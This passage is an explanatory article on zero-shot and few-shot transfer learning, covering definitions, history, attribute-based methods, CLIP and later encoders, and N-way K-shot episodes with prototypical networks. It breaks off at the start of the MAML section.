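# Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Transfer: What the Number of Target Examples Says About Generalisation

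## What transfer learning is and what a shot counts

Transfer learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from one body of data and then uses what it learned on a different task, usually one with few examples of its own. A test of such a system is zero-shot if the system receives no examples of the new task beforehand, one-shot if it receives one, few-shot if it receives a small number, and many-shot if it receives a large number. Researchers use these labels in work on images, language, forecasting and robotics, with slightly different meanings in each field.

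Suppose a shop has 50,000 camera reviews that its staff have marked as favourable or unfavourable, and it has trained a program on them to mark new ones. The shop then starts selling kettles and wants the program to sort kettle reviews too. The camera reviews are the source data, meaning everything a model learns from before it is given the new task. For a present-day language model, that includes the very large body of text used in pre-training, the first broad stage of training, which happens before anyone has chosen a particular target. Sorting the kettle reviews is the target task, on which the shop will judge the program.

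Each collection of reviews has a distribution, which is how often each kind of review and each word appears. "Limescale" is common in kettle reviews and almost absent from the others. A domain is a kind of input together with its distribution, so camera reviews and kettle reviews are two domains. Generalisation means getting answers right on items that were not in the training data. A new camera review is a mild test of generalisation because it comes from the distribution the program learned from. Kettle reviews are out-of-distribution, but that term means little unless one also says what differs. Here the product changes, while the language and the two labels stay the same.

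In 2009, Pan and Yang's *A Survey on Transfer Learning* defined these ideas formally, with product reviews among its motivating examples. A domain is a pair {𝒳, P(X)}, the space of possible inputs and the probability of each. A task is a pair {𝒴, P(Y|X)}, the set of possible labels and the probability of each label given an input. Transfer learning uses knowledge from the source to try to improve a predictor for the target when the domains or tasks differ. The shop could meet all four kinds of difference that this definition allows. Reviews in another language would change the input space, while English kettle reviews change only the probabilities of the inputs. Star ratings from one to five would change the set of labels. The probability of a label given an input can also change, since "sharp" is praise for a lens and a complaint about the rim of a kettle.

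Under this definition, transfer learning can fail. Pan and Yang use the term "negative transfer" for cases in which source knowledge makes the target predictor worse. For example, a program that has learned to treat "sharp" as praise could do worse on some kettle reviews than one that started from scratch. *A Three-Stage Bayesian Transfer Learning Framework to Improve Predictions in Data-Scarce Domains* (2025) repeats the definition nearly unchanged, with the example of engineers who take a model trained to recognise objects in photographs and adapt it to X-ray images.

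### From zero-shot to many-shot

A shot is one target example that the learner receives, normally with the right answer. If the shop runs its camera program unchanged on kettle reviews, that is zero-shot. If staff first label eight kettle reviews and let the program learn from them, it is few-shot. If they label 20,000, it is ordinary supervised learning that starts from the camera program.

No fixed number separates few from many. Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, put few at "up to ten points but usually five". Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024), in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, call a system that trains on 32 examples "few-shot". Pan and Yang require only that the number of target examples be zero or more and, in most cases, far smaller than the number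 of source examples. That relative standard is probably the sensible one, because 32 examples are few compared with the 145,000 that an earlier system used for the same fact-checking task, but would be plenty for a task that people normally learn from ten.

### What the count leaves unstated

Three things go into any such system, and one line can hold them:

*f* = *A*(*S*, *Dₙ*, *d*)

Here *f* is the finished predictor, *A* is the procedure that produces it, and *S* is the source data. *Dₙ* is the set of *n* target examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). The task description, *d*, is any information about the target other than examples, such as a class name, a list of attributes or an instruction in plain English. The shot count is *n*, so two five-shot systems can differ greatly in *S* and *d*. In a zero-shot system *D₀* is empty, but *S* and *d* can contain any amount of information.

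Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, give a small case in which the description takes the place of target examples. Each item has three digits, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and the learner must predict a fourth, Y. In the source data, Y is X₁ − X₂, wrapped round to stay between 0 and 9, plus random noise that leaves the answer unchanged 91% of the time. In the target, Y is X₃ − X₂, with the same wrapping and noise. A learner that knows the same noisy subtraction produces Y in both places, and knows which two digits go into it in each, can learn the subtraction from source data and replace X₁ with X₃, without any target examples.

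Without that knowledge, the source data give no sign that X₃ matters in the target, but a few target examples can supply the missing information. Three digits allow only six ordered pairs, so the learner can build six candidate predictors from the source data and keep the one that best fits the target examples. If the digits vary independently, five examples will usually be enough to identify the right predictor. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim develop a similar general method for targets that chain several such operations.

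Their error bounds also show when the source data stop helping. If source and target share the rule that produces Y, and the learner knows how the inputs line up, the bound shrinks as the number of source examples grows, and *n* hardly matters. If the rule differs, the bound shrinks only with *n*. The setting is artificial. The variables are discrete, there are no hidden common causes, and in the zero-shot case the learner is given a correct description of how source and target relate. Real descriptions are rarely that exact. But the trade-off between *d* and *n* is general, and it bears on Pan and Yang's older assumption that the learner needs some labelled target data when the target task differs from the source task. Zero-shot learning is an attempt to use a description instead.

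### Where the names come from

The term "one-shot" came into use before "zero-shot". *Sparse Representations for Fast, One-Shot Learning* (Yip and Sussman, 1997) describes a program that learned rules for the sounds of English nouns and verbs "from a few examples", so "one-shot" was used loosely from early on.

An early example in computer vision is *Learning from One Example in Machine Vision by Sharing Probability Densities* (Miller, 2002). It began from the euro sign, then a new symbol that people could recognise in any handwriting after seeing it once. Miller measured how images of handwritten letters vary in position and shape, then assumed that digits vary in the same way. With that knowledge and one example of each digit, a classifier reached 88.6% accuracy. Miller had picked the ten examples by hand, which is a form of help that the count of one example per digit leaves out.

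Fei-Fei, Fergus and Perona (2003) introduced the term "one-shot" to computer vision in *A Bayesian Approach to Unsupervised One-Shot Learning of Object Categories*, although their program learned its new category from one to five images. In their fuller 2006 paper, *One-Shot Learning of Object Categories*, they said it was possible to learn from "just one, or a handful, of images", and noted that a category typically took thousands. Their method turns knowledge of earlier categories into a prior, which describes which models of an object are plausible before any image of the new category is seen, and then updates that prior with the new images.

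Larochelle, Bengio and Courville (2006) were by then presenting the next step down, a task with no training data, in *Generalizing to a zero-data task*. *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio, 2008) formally defined the problem as one in which the model has a description of the new class or task but no examples of it. A year later, *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, by Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, used the now-standard name "zero-shot learning" for training a classifier to recognise classes missing from its training set. In both the 2008 and 2009 papers, only *n* was zero, and a description took the place of the examples.

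### Three meanings of zero-shot

"Zero-shot" now covers at least three situations, and what is absent differs from one to the next.

Palatucci and colleagues used "zero-shot" for learning to recognise a class that has no labelled examples in the source data, such as recognising zebras from a description. Some authors still use the term only in this sense. Jafarzadeh and colleagues define a zero-shot learner without mentioning a number, as an agent that uses attributes of classes, such as colour or number of legs, and rules, such as dictionary entries. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) also ties zero-shot learning to unseen classes. It uses the term "domain generalisation" when the classes stay fixed and only the domain is new, as when a phone must recognise walking in a user whose data it never had.

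In work on language models, "zero-shot" usually describes a prompt that contains an instruction and a question but no worked examples. The source data may still contain thousands of instances of the same task. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) apply this usage to vision in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They trained a model only to predict one frame from another, using 868 hours of video from cameras that young children wore. To find an object's outline, they shift a small patch of it, have the model predict the next frame, and see which pixels move with the patch. The model receives no labelled outlines during training or testing. The procedure, which people devised, serves as the task description in place of a written instruction.

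The third usage concerns a dataset. Engineers train a model on one labelled dataset and run it on another without further training. The source data may contain many examples of the same task, but none from the new dataset.

Strong and colleagues call the last usage "zero-shot transfer" and distinguish it from "zero-shot generalization", where the task or domain is new to the model. They study fact verification, in which a system reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient to do either. One system they compare, ProoFVer, learned this task from 145,000 examples. When it is run on a collection of climate claims that it never trained on, it is zero-shot in the dataset sense but not in the unseen-class sense, because its training data included all the verdicts. Another system, QA-NatVer, trained on 64 examples, so it is few-shot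 in its training but zero-shot in its testing.

Zero-NatVer, built by Strong and colleagues, prompts a general language model and trains on no fact-checking data. It beat the trained systems on every collection of real-world claims. Its advantage may come partly from its language model, Llama 3, which is newer than the BART model ProoFVer used, so the result does not show that 145,000 examples were useless. Zero-NatVer's shot count is correctly zero, but it does use unlabelled target data. It asks the model many yes-or-no questions in different wordings and weights the wordings by the model's confidence in its answers, measured over the whole dataset.

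### What one shot is

The unit changes from field to field as well. The table gives the usual conventions; individual papers depart from them.

| Field | One shot is usually | Counted per | What a zero-shot learner still receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | one labelled image | class | class names, attributes or a text description |
| Language-model prompting | one worked example, question and answer together | prompt | an instruction and the question itself |
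| Forecasting | one extra example series, or one past stretch of a series paired with what followed | prompt or target dataset; some papers give a percentage of the training data instead | the past values of the series to forecast |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | one episode, meaning one complete attempt, or one demonstration | new task | observations as it acts, and sometimes a stated goal |

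The same number of shots can mean different things in different settings. In image classification, "K-shot" means K labelled samples per class (*Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains*, 2025), so a five-shot test with ten classes supplies fifty images. A five-shot prompt for a ten-class problem contains only five examples in total, so at least five classes have none. A zero-shot forecaster may receive several hundred past readings from the series it has to continue, none of which count as shots. In reinforcement learning, one episode can contain thousands of observations and actions.

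Even in prompting, the number of worked examples can differ from the number of target examples. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) studies in-context learning, in which a model is given examples in its input and its weights don't change, when knowledge has to cross from a source dataset to a different target dataset. A prompt with four worked examples from law and a question from medicine is usually called four-shot, but it is zero-shot with respect to the target because none of the examples come from medicine.

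## Zero-shot learning: a description in place of examples

A learner with no examples of a class, and no other information about it, can only guess. Suppose a program has to sort photographs into class 17 and class 43, and nothing in its source data links either number to any kind of picture. It will be right about half the time. If someone adds that class 17 is the okapi, a brown animal with striped legs, and class 43 is the numbat, a small animal with a striped back and a bushy tail, the program can do better. To use these descriptions, it must have learned from its source data what stripes, legs and tails look like. Zero-shot learning therefore needs a description of the target and source data that connect the terms of the description to inputs. Methods differ in the form of the description and in where they use it in the calculation.

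### Joining the description to the input, or turning it into a classifier

Larochelle and colleagues defined the problem in 2008 and set out two designs. Let x be the input, such as the pixel values of an image, and let d(y) be the description of class y, also written as a list of numbers.

One design joins the input features x and the class description d(y) into one list and trains a single model to predict whether the input belongs to the described class. To score a new class, the model takes that class's description. x and d(y) have to interact inside the model. If it only added up weighted values, the score for class y would be w·x + v·d(y), where w and v are the learned weights. Since w·x is the same for every class, the class with the largest v·d(y) would score highest for every input.

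The other design learns a function that turns a description into a classifier. In the simplest version, the model learns a matrix A that converts the description d(y) of class y into one weight for each input value. The score is xᵀA d(y), which multiplies each value of the input x by its weight and adds up the results. The model can fit A using only the seen classes, those with labelled examples in the source data. A then turns the description of an unseen class into a working classifier without any images of that class.

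Larochelle and colleagues tried the idea on character recognition, using a small bitmap of each character's standard shape as its description. The model learned from images of some characters and then had to recognise others it had not seen in training. They also tried it on a ranking problem from drug discovery, and found that the descriptions let their models generalise to classes and tasks for which they had no training data.

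A bitmap of the letter R is an odd description of the letter because it is also an example of it. Larochelle and colleagues accepted this overlap, remarking that one-shot learning is a special case of their own problem in which the description of a class is one of its examples. Whether such a test counts as zero-shot or one-shot can therefore depend on whether the experimenter calls the bitmap a description or an example.

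### Predicting features, then looking up the class

Palatucci and colleagues used a description that people can read, made up of answers to fixed questions. Their example has five questions: is the animal furry, does it have a tail, can it breathe underwater, is it carnivorous, and is it slow-moving? With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a dog is {1, 1, 0, 1, 0}. The table compares the dog with three other animals, added here to show how the method works.

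| Animal | Furry | Tail | Breathes underwater | Carnivorous | Slow-moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rabbit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shark | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tortoise | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the source data contain labelled photographs of many animals but no dogs. Training starts by replacing each label with that animal's row of answers, so "cat" becomes furry, tailed, not aquatic, and so on. The system then learns to predict each answer from the photograph. Given a new photograph, it predicts all five answers and picks the class whose row differs from them in the fewest places (the smallest Hamming distance). If the predictions are {1, 1, 0, 1, 0}, the nearest row is the dog's, so the system answers "dog" without having trained on a photograph of one.

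Palatucci and colleagues write this as H = L(S(x)), where S maps the input to features and L maps the features to a class. The method needs a knowledge base, a table of descriptions that covers more classes than the labelled examples do. Each class also needs a different description. A cat would probably get the same five answers as a dog, in which case training could not separate them.

Rows that are merely close cause trouble too. Dog and rabbit differ in one answer, so a single wrong prediction, on whether the animal is carnivorous, turns a dog into a rabbit. If every class differed from every other in at least three answers, the system could make any one mistake and still find the right row. The number of mistakes that a class can tolerate, τ, sets how accurate the feature predictors must be, and from that Palatucci and colleagues derived how many source examples are enough to train them:

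M ≥ (p/τ) × [4 log₂(2/δ) + 8(k + 1) log₂(13p/τ)]

Here p is the number of yes-or-no features, k is the number of measurements in each input, and δ is the accepted probability that a given feature predictor has an error rate above τ/p. The paper writes "log" without a base, but the formula comes from a textbook by Tom Mitchell, one of the paper's four authors, and the textbook uses base 2.

For p = 10, τ = 1, k = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bracket is 4 × 5.32 + 88 × 7.02, or about 639. Multiplying by p/τ = 10 gives about 6,400 source examples, none of which has to come from the target class. Natural logarithms would give about 4,400.

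These examples give a modest guarantee. If the ten predictors succeed or fail independently, all of them reach 90% accuracy with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Ten such predictors then make at most one mistake between them with probability 0.74. The combined probability is 0.44, before allowing for any confusion between neighbouring classes. Lowering δ to 0.005 takes only about 130 more examples and raises the combined probability to 0.70. Going much higher requires predictors more accurate than 90%, and the number of examples needed grows slightly faster than the inverse of the permitted error.

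A more serious gap in the argument is that the bound on each predictor holds only for inputs from the distribution that supplied its training examples, and images of an unseen class come from outside that distribution. A fur detector trained on cats and bears may not work on a poodle. The theorem assumes that the features carry over from seen to unseen classes, which is what a zero-shot experiment has to test.

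### Reading words from brain scans

Palatucci and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records activity across the brain. Nine people each viewed 60 concrete nouns with small line drawings, five nouns from each of 12 categories such as animals and vehicles, and thought about each object's properties for several seconds. For each person, the researchers averaged six scans per word into one image and kept 500 of its roughly 20,000 locations. The system had to identify the word the person was thinking about.

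They compared two kinds of description. For the first, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated each word from 1 to 5 on 218 questions, such as whether the thing is man-made and whether one can hold it. The second recorded how often each word occurs in a large body of web text alongside each of the 5,000 most frequent words, and used no human judgement about the words.

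In the main test, the researchers held out two words, trained the system on the scans for the other 58, and had it match each held-out scan to one of the two held-out words. They did this for all 1,770 possible pairs. Averaged over the nine people, accuracy was 80.9% with the human answers and 69.7% with the word counts, compared with 50% for chance. With the human answers, individual accuracy ranged from 71.9% to 90.3%.

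Choosing between two words is an easy test, so the system also had to pick the held-out word from 941 nouns. It named the exact word in 26 of 540 attempts with the human answers and in 22 with the word counts, where guessing would average less than one. Many of its misses were close. For one person's scan of "celery", its top five guesses were beet, artichoke, grape, cabbage and celery. When the candidates were the 59 training words and the held-out one, it chose correctly only 12 times in 540, against 9 by chance, because such a system tends to choose the classes it trained on.

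This is good evidence that features can carry over to a new class that is fairly similar to the training classes. Each category had five words, so even when both held-out words were animals, the training data still included scans for three other animals. The count of zero target examples also excludes the 218 answers that people had given about each held-out word.

### One score for every pair of image and class

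Work on images in the following decade mostly replaced the separate feature predictors with a single score for how well an image and a class description fit together. Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, compared ten methods and wrote the most common form of this compatibility function as

F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

where θ(x) is a list of numbers that summarises the image, φ(y) is the description of the class, and W is a matrix that the system learns. The answer is the class with the highest score. In their tests θ(x) had 2,048 numbers, taken from a network pre-trained to recognise objects. For a set of 50 animals φ(y) had 85 attributes, so W contained 2,048 × 85, or about 174,000, learned numbers.

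The formula generalises Larochelle and colleagues' description-to-classifier design, since Wφ(y) is a set of classifier weights computed from the description. If the terms are grouped the other way, it resembles Palatucci and colleagues' method, because θ(x)ᵀW converts the image into a list with one entry per attribute, which the score then compares with each class's description.

Training differs from attribute prediction, though. A method called DeViSE adds a penalty whenever a wrong class scores within a set margin of the right one:

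Σ over seen classes y of max(0, Δ(yₙ, y) + F(xₙ, y) − F(xₙ, yₙ))

Here yₙ is the correct class of training image xₙ and Δ is the margin. Two other methods, ALE and SJE, use the same score but put more weight on the wrong classes that rank highest, and SJE penalises only the wrong class that violates the margin most. All three methods fit W to the final decision, whereas separate attribute predictors are also trained on attributes that do not help to tell the classes apart. That may be why Direct Attribute Prediction, the best-known of the older methods that predict attributes separately, had done poorly against compatibility methods in earlier comparisons.

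Some methods do not use a learned W. ConSE averages the description vectors of the seen classes an image most resembles, weighted by their probabilities. If a zebra image is classified as 60% horse and 40% tiger, its vector falls between those two, and ConSE picks the unseen class with the nearest vector, ideally zebra.

The need for descriptions limited this approach. People had annotated 85 attributes for the animals, 312 for a collection of 200 bird species and 102 for a collection of scenes. Nobody had done this for all 21,000 classes of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, so Xian and colleagues described those classes with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from how words occur in text. Using the name alone takes far less work, but it depends on what the source data have already connected to that name.

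### How CLIP turns class names into a classifier

OpenAI's CLIP took this approach to a much larger scale. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet along with the text that accompanied each. They trained two networks together, one that turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) and one that does the same for text. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 matching pairs, raises the similarity between the two embeddings in each pair, and lowers it for the roughly one billion mismatched pairings in the batch.

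To classify photographs into, say, the 1,000 categories of the standard ImageNet test, CLIP needs only their names. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog."
2. Run each sentence through the text network and scale the result to length 1, which gives one vector t per class.
3. Run the photograph through the image network and scale the result to length 1, which gives a vector v.
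4. Compare v with every t and choose the closest.

*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) writes out the last step as a formula for the probability of class y:

p(y | x) = exp(v·t_y / T) / Σⱼ exp(v·tⱼ / T)

The sum runs over all the classes. T, the temperature, is a number learned in training that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the closest match. At T = 0.01, the smallest value Radford and colleagues allowed, similarities of 0.27 for "dog" and 0.24 for "cat" make "dog" about twenty times as probable as "cat".

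The vectors t serve as classifier weights, so the text network maps descriptions to classifiers. CLIP multiplies each network's output by a learned matrix before comparing the results, so apart from the scaling to length 1, its score has the same form as the earlier compatibility functions, θ(x)ᵀWφ(y), where W is the product of the two matrices. The main differences are that CLIP also trains θ and φ, and that it learns from 400 million free-form texts instead of a few dozen labelled classes.

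The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 11.5% for Visual N-Grams, an earlier zero-shot system. CLIP's score matches that of ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. Radford and colleagues warn against crediting the method alone for the improvement over Visual N-Grams, because CLIP was trained with ten times as much data and probably over a thousand times as much computing.

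Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean generalising to an unseen dataset, as a proxy for the unseen tasks that Larochelle and colleagues had in mind. The classes are seldom new, since the 400 million captioned training pictures will have included many common ones, such as dogs. Radford and colleagues concede that many popular image collections do not correspond to any clear real-world task, and that results on these measure robustness to a change of distribution more than the ability to take on a new task.

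A class name can be a poor description. ImageNet has one class for cranes that fly and another for cranes on building sites, and the word "crane" alone gives both the same vector. In a collection of pet photographs, "boxer" means a breed of dog, but the text network could just as easily place the word near athletes. Adding context to the name helps, and choosing that context well is itself a form of tuning. Two of the datasets that Radford and colleagues wanted to use, one of flowers and one of German traffic signs, seemed to have numbered classes without names, which makes zero-shot transfer impossible until someone supplies the names.

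CLIP was also weak at tasks that its training captions rarely cover, such as counting objects in computer-generated scenes, judging the distance to the nearest car and detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue. Radford and colleagues doubt whether zero-shot transfer is a meaningful test for tasks like tumour detection, with which almost no human has prior experience either. A person new to the task would also need to see some examples.

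### Successors to CLIP

By 2025 and 2026 several encoders had overtaken CLIP, and nearly all of them still classify by finding the closest class name. CLIP learns to pick the right text for an image from the whole batch. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, instead treats each pairing of an image and a text in the batch as a separate yes-or-no question about whether they match. It also adds training on captions and on details within the image, and uses web pages in 109 languages. Perception Encoder, which Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) built at Meta, keeps CLIP's objective and improves the training with larger batches, a higher final image resolution and a last stage on video. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aims to match text to parts of an image as well as the whole.

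| Encoder | Year | Images in its main training set | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2021 | 400 million | 76.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 2025 | 10 billion | 85.0% |
| Perception Encoder | 2025 | 5.4 billion | 85.4% |
| TIPSv2 | 2026 | 116 million | 80.7% |

These are the best or largest models in each family, and they differ in size and image resolution as well as data. TIPSv2 does well for a model trained on 116 million images, partly because Cao and colleagues used other models to write fuller captions for them. It can also label regions of an image by giving each small patch the class name whose vector is nearest. These labels are much rougher than its whole-image labels. With 150 possible classes, the predicted and true regions overlap by about 25% on average.

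The effect of source data is easiest to see when the method stays fixed. *GoldiCLIP* (2026) lists zero-shot scores for the original SigLIP method trained on 30 million images and on 10 billion. With the larger collection, the score rises only from 91.0% to 92.3% on CIFAR-10, a test with ten everyday classes such as cats and trucks, but from 22.0% to 90.8% on a test of car models. The car names are the same in both cases, but the larger collection is more likely to contain enough captioned pictures of each car model for its name to be useful.

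Larochelle and colleagues' other design, in which the description is part of the input, has also returned. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image network that takes, along with the picture, a written instruction that affects which aspects of the image the embedding records. The network's ImageNet accuracy rose from 49.3% with no instruction to 68.2% with "Classify the main object," but ordinary SigLIP encoders of the same size score above 82% with no instruction.

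### Any-task inference

In *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*, McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026) use the term "any-task inference" for describing a task to a model and getting an answer, whatever the training data contained. They define a model as capable of any-task inference over a stated set of tasks if some procedure takes any input and any task from that set and returns a probability for each possible answer, with no further training.

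The definition is weak on purpose. It sets no standard of accuracy, so a model that answers every task badly, or gives the same answer to all of them, satisfies it. It does not require the model to handle data or tasks from a new distribution, and it places no condition on how the model was trained. A hospital model that predicts twenty fixed outcomes from a patient's record qualifies if those twenty are the whole set of tasks, but few people would call it zero-shot, because training may well have covered all of them. McDermott and colleagues point out that any-task and zero-shot inference nearly coincide when the tasks form a continuous range, because a task drawn at random will almost surely not have come up in training. A claim of any-task inference is therefore informative only when the set of tasks is specified.

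The framework also allows a design that Larochelle and colleagues did not list, in which the task description acts on the model's output. Some medical models take only a patient's history and simulate possible futures one event at a time. A short program then estimates the chance of readmission within 30 days by calculating the share of simulated futures that include a readmission in that period, without the network receiving the question.

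In any of these designs the description may fail to pin down the task. McDermott and colleagues' example is a pair of tasks, predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 7 days and predicting whether the patient will return within 30. If the description of both is "predict readmission", a patient who returns on day 20 should get "no" under one task and "yes" under the other, and the model cannot tell which is wanted. They measure the loss as

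Δ_ρ = h(y | x, r) − h(y | x, t)

Here h is an ideal predictor's remaining uncertainty about the answer y. In the first term the predictor has the input x and the description r, and in the second it has the input and the true task t. The symbol ρ is the method of turning tasks into descriptions. Δ_ρ is zero if the description identifies the task exactly, and it is largest if every task gets the same description.

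As an invented example, suppose a patient has a 10% chance of returning within 7 days and a 30% chance of returning within 30, and the two tasks are equally common. Given only the description "predict readmission", the best prediction is 20%, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.72 bits. Knowing which task is meant lowers the average uncertainty to 0.68 bits. The difference, about 0.05 bits, is Δ_ρ for this patient. McDermott and colleagues prove that a model's total error is Δ_ρ plus its error relative to the best predictor that has only the description. More source data or a larger network can reduce the second part but not Δ_ρ.

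The cat and dog with identical rows of features and the two cranes with one name are the same kind of failure, and either a fuller description or examples can fix them. Examples can do so because the framework treats labelled examples as one more way of representing a task, which generalises Larochelle and colleagues' remark about one-shot learning. McDermott and colleagues therefore count TabPFN, a model that takes a table of labelled rows as part of its input, as capable of any-task inference, though they acknowledge that some readers will object. It follows from the definition that adding a second, independent representation of the task to the first never increases Δ_ρ. A single patient who came back on day 20 and is labelled "no" rules out the 30-day task, as long as the example includes the date of return.

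## Few-shot learning: adapting to a few labelled examples

In the hospital example, one labelled patient was enough to show which task was meant. In classic few-shot tests, labelled examples are the only information about the target. The classes have numbers instead of names, so the learner must use a few examples of each to work out what separates them. A neural network trained from scratch on five photographs would mostly memorise them, so few-shot methods first learn from source data. They differ in what they learn from that data and in how they then use the labelled examples.

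### The N-way K-shot episode

Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, set out the form of test that became standard for image classification. The tester divides a dataset by class. The seen classes, with all their labels, are the source data, and the test uses only the unseen ones. Each test problem is an episode (a different use of the word from the one in reinforcement learning), which has four steps:

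1. Pick N unseen classes at random.
2. Pick K labelled examples of each. These N × K examples are the support set.
3. Pick other items from the same N classes and hide their labels. These are the queries.
4. Have the learner assign each query to one of the N classes, and record the share it gets right.

The published score is the average over many episodes, often 600 or 1,000, each with newly drawn classes and examples. Much of the early work used two datasets, Omniglot and miniImageNet. Omniglot has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. miniImageNet, which Vinyals and colleagues made from ImageNet, has 100 classes with 600 small colour photographs each.

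A few-shot score is hard to interpret without N, the number of classes to choose from, and K, the number of labelled examples (shots) per class. Guessing gets 1/N of the queries right, which is 20% with 5 classes and 5% with 20, and each added class is another possible wrong answer. On Omniglot with one shot, Vinyals and colleagues' method scored 98.1% with 5 classes and 93.8% with 20. Comparing pixels scored 41.7% and 26.7% on the same tests, and 63.2% with 5 classes and five shots.

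No fixed correction converts one setting into another, because changing N can also change which method is best. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, tested the same trained models at 5, 10 and 20 ways with five shots. On a small network, RelationNet, which trains part of its network to judge how alike two images are, practically tied for first of five methods at 5 ways with 66.6%, but came fourth at 20 ways with 33.7%, when the leader had 38.0%.

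Two tests with the same N and K can also differ greatly in difficulty. Vinyals and colleagues trained on ImageNet with 118 classes held out, then ran 5-way one-shot episodes on those classes. Their method scored 93.2% when the held-out classes were chosen at random, but 58.8% when they were ImageNet's 118 dog classes, because every episode then required telling five kinds of dog apart.

### Comparing a query with class averages

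The simplest way to use a support set is to compare each query with it. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, train a network f that turns an image into an embedding, as CLIP's image network does. For each class k in the episode, they average the embeddings of its K support examples to get a prototype:

c_k = (1/K) Σ f(xᵢ)

The model assigns the query to the class with the nearest prototype. The probability of class k is exp(−d_k) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ), where d_k is the squared distance from the query to c_k, the prototype of class k. The network's weights stay fixed for new classes.

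Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Class A has support examples at (1, 1) and (3, 1), class B has them at (5, 4) and (7, 6), and the query is at (3.5, 3). Averaging the two examples in each class gives prototypes at (2, 1) for A and (6, 5) for B. The query's squared distance is 1.5² + 2² = 6.25 to A's prototype and 2.5² + 2² = 10.25 to B's, so it is classified as A. With only the first example of each class, it is classified as B. The table also shows every possible one-shot draw.

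| Support examples | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four (two-shot) | 6.25 | 10.25 | A |
| (1, 1) and (5, 4) | 10.25 | 3.25 | B |
| (3, 1) and (5, 4) | 4.25 | 3.25 | B |
| (1, 1) and (7, 6) | 10.25 | 21.25 | A |
| (3, 1) and (7, 6) | 4.25 | 21.25 | A |

With one shot, the answer depends entirely on which example of B is drawn. The probabilities don't show this, since the two-shot classifier gives A a probability of 98%, while the one-shot classifier that uses (1, 1) and (5, 4) gives B 99.9%. Averaging helps because the standard deviation of an average of K independent examples is smaller than that of a single example by a factor of √K.

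The answer also depends on the comparison rule. Matching Networks take a weighted vote over all the support examples instead of averaging each class, with more weight on examples that are more similar to the query. Vinyals and colleagues measured similarity by the angle between embeddings, but the two rules can also give different answers with the squared distances used here. If each example's weight is exp(−d), then (5, 4) gets 73% of the total weight because it is the closest point, and the two-shot answer becomes B. Snell and colleagues point out that the two approaches are equivalent at one shot, where the average of a class is its only example.

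Multiplying out the squared distance shows that a prototype is also a set of classifier weights. Apart from a term that is the same for every class, the score for class k is 2c_k·f(x) − c_k·c_k. Snell and colleagues also describe a zero-shot version in which a second network computes c_k from a description of the class. CLIP's class-name vectors also serve as classifier weights.

Snell and colleagues train f on episodes made from the seen classes. In each episode, the network builds prototypes from a pretend support set, classifies pretend queries, and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. This is a form of meta-learning, in which the training data are small tasks. Vinyals and colleagues had argued that training should match the test, so a network meant for 5-way one-shot problems should be trained on them. Snell and colleagues matched the number of shots but got better results by training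 with more classes than the test has. For 5-way one-shot tests on miniImageNet, they used 30-way training episodes.

### How much the draw of examples matters

A score averaged over hundreds of episodes looks steadier than the method would be in any single use. Snell and colleagues report 49.42% ± 0.78 for 5-way one-shot classification on miniImageNet, where 0.78 is half the width of a 95% confidence interval over 600 episodes. The standard deviation between episodes is therefore 0.78 / 1.96 × √600, or about 10 points. With 75 queries per episode, the random choice of queries would account for a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the draw of classes and support examples for about 8 (the variances add, so 6² + 8² = 10²).

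The ± 0.78 therefore shows that the average is precise, but someone with one photograph of each of five things could easily get 40% or 60% accuracy. When two methods differ by one or two percentage points, the choice of photographs may matter more than the choice of method.

### A starting point that adapts in a few steps

Prototypes suit classification, but they do not directly apply to tasks such as predicting a curve or controlling a robot. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, a method that works for any model trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent calculates how changing each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the model's error, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. MAML looks for starting weights that let the model learn a new task in one or a few such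 steps, using only a few examples.

Its training uses two nested updates. Let θ be the starting weights. For each of a batch of practice tasks i, the inner update takes a gradient step on K examples of that task:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇L_i(θ)

The adapted weights θ′ᵢ are then tried on new examples from the same task. The outer update changes the starting weights to lower the total loss after adaptation:

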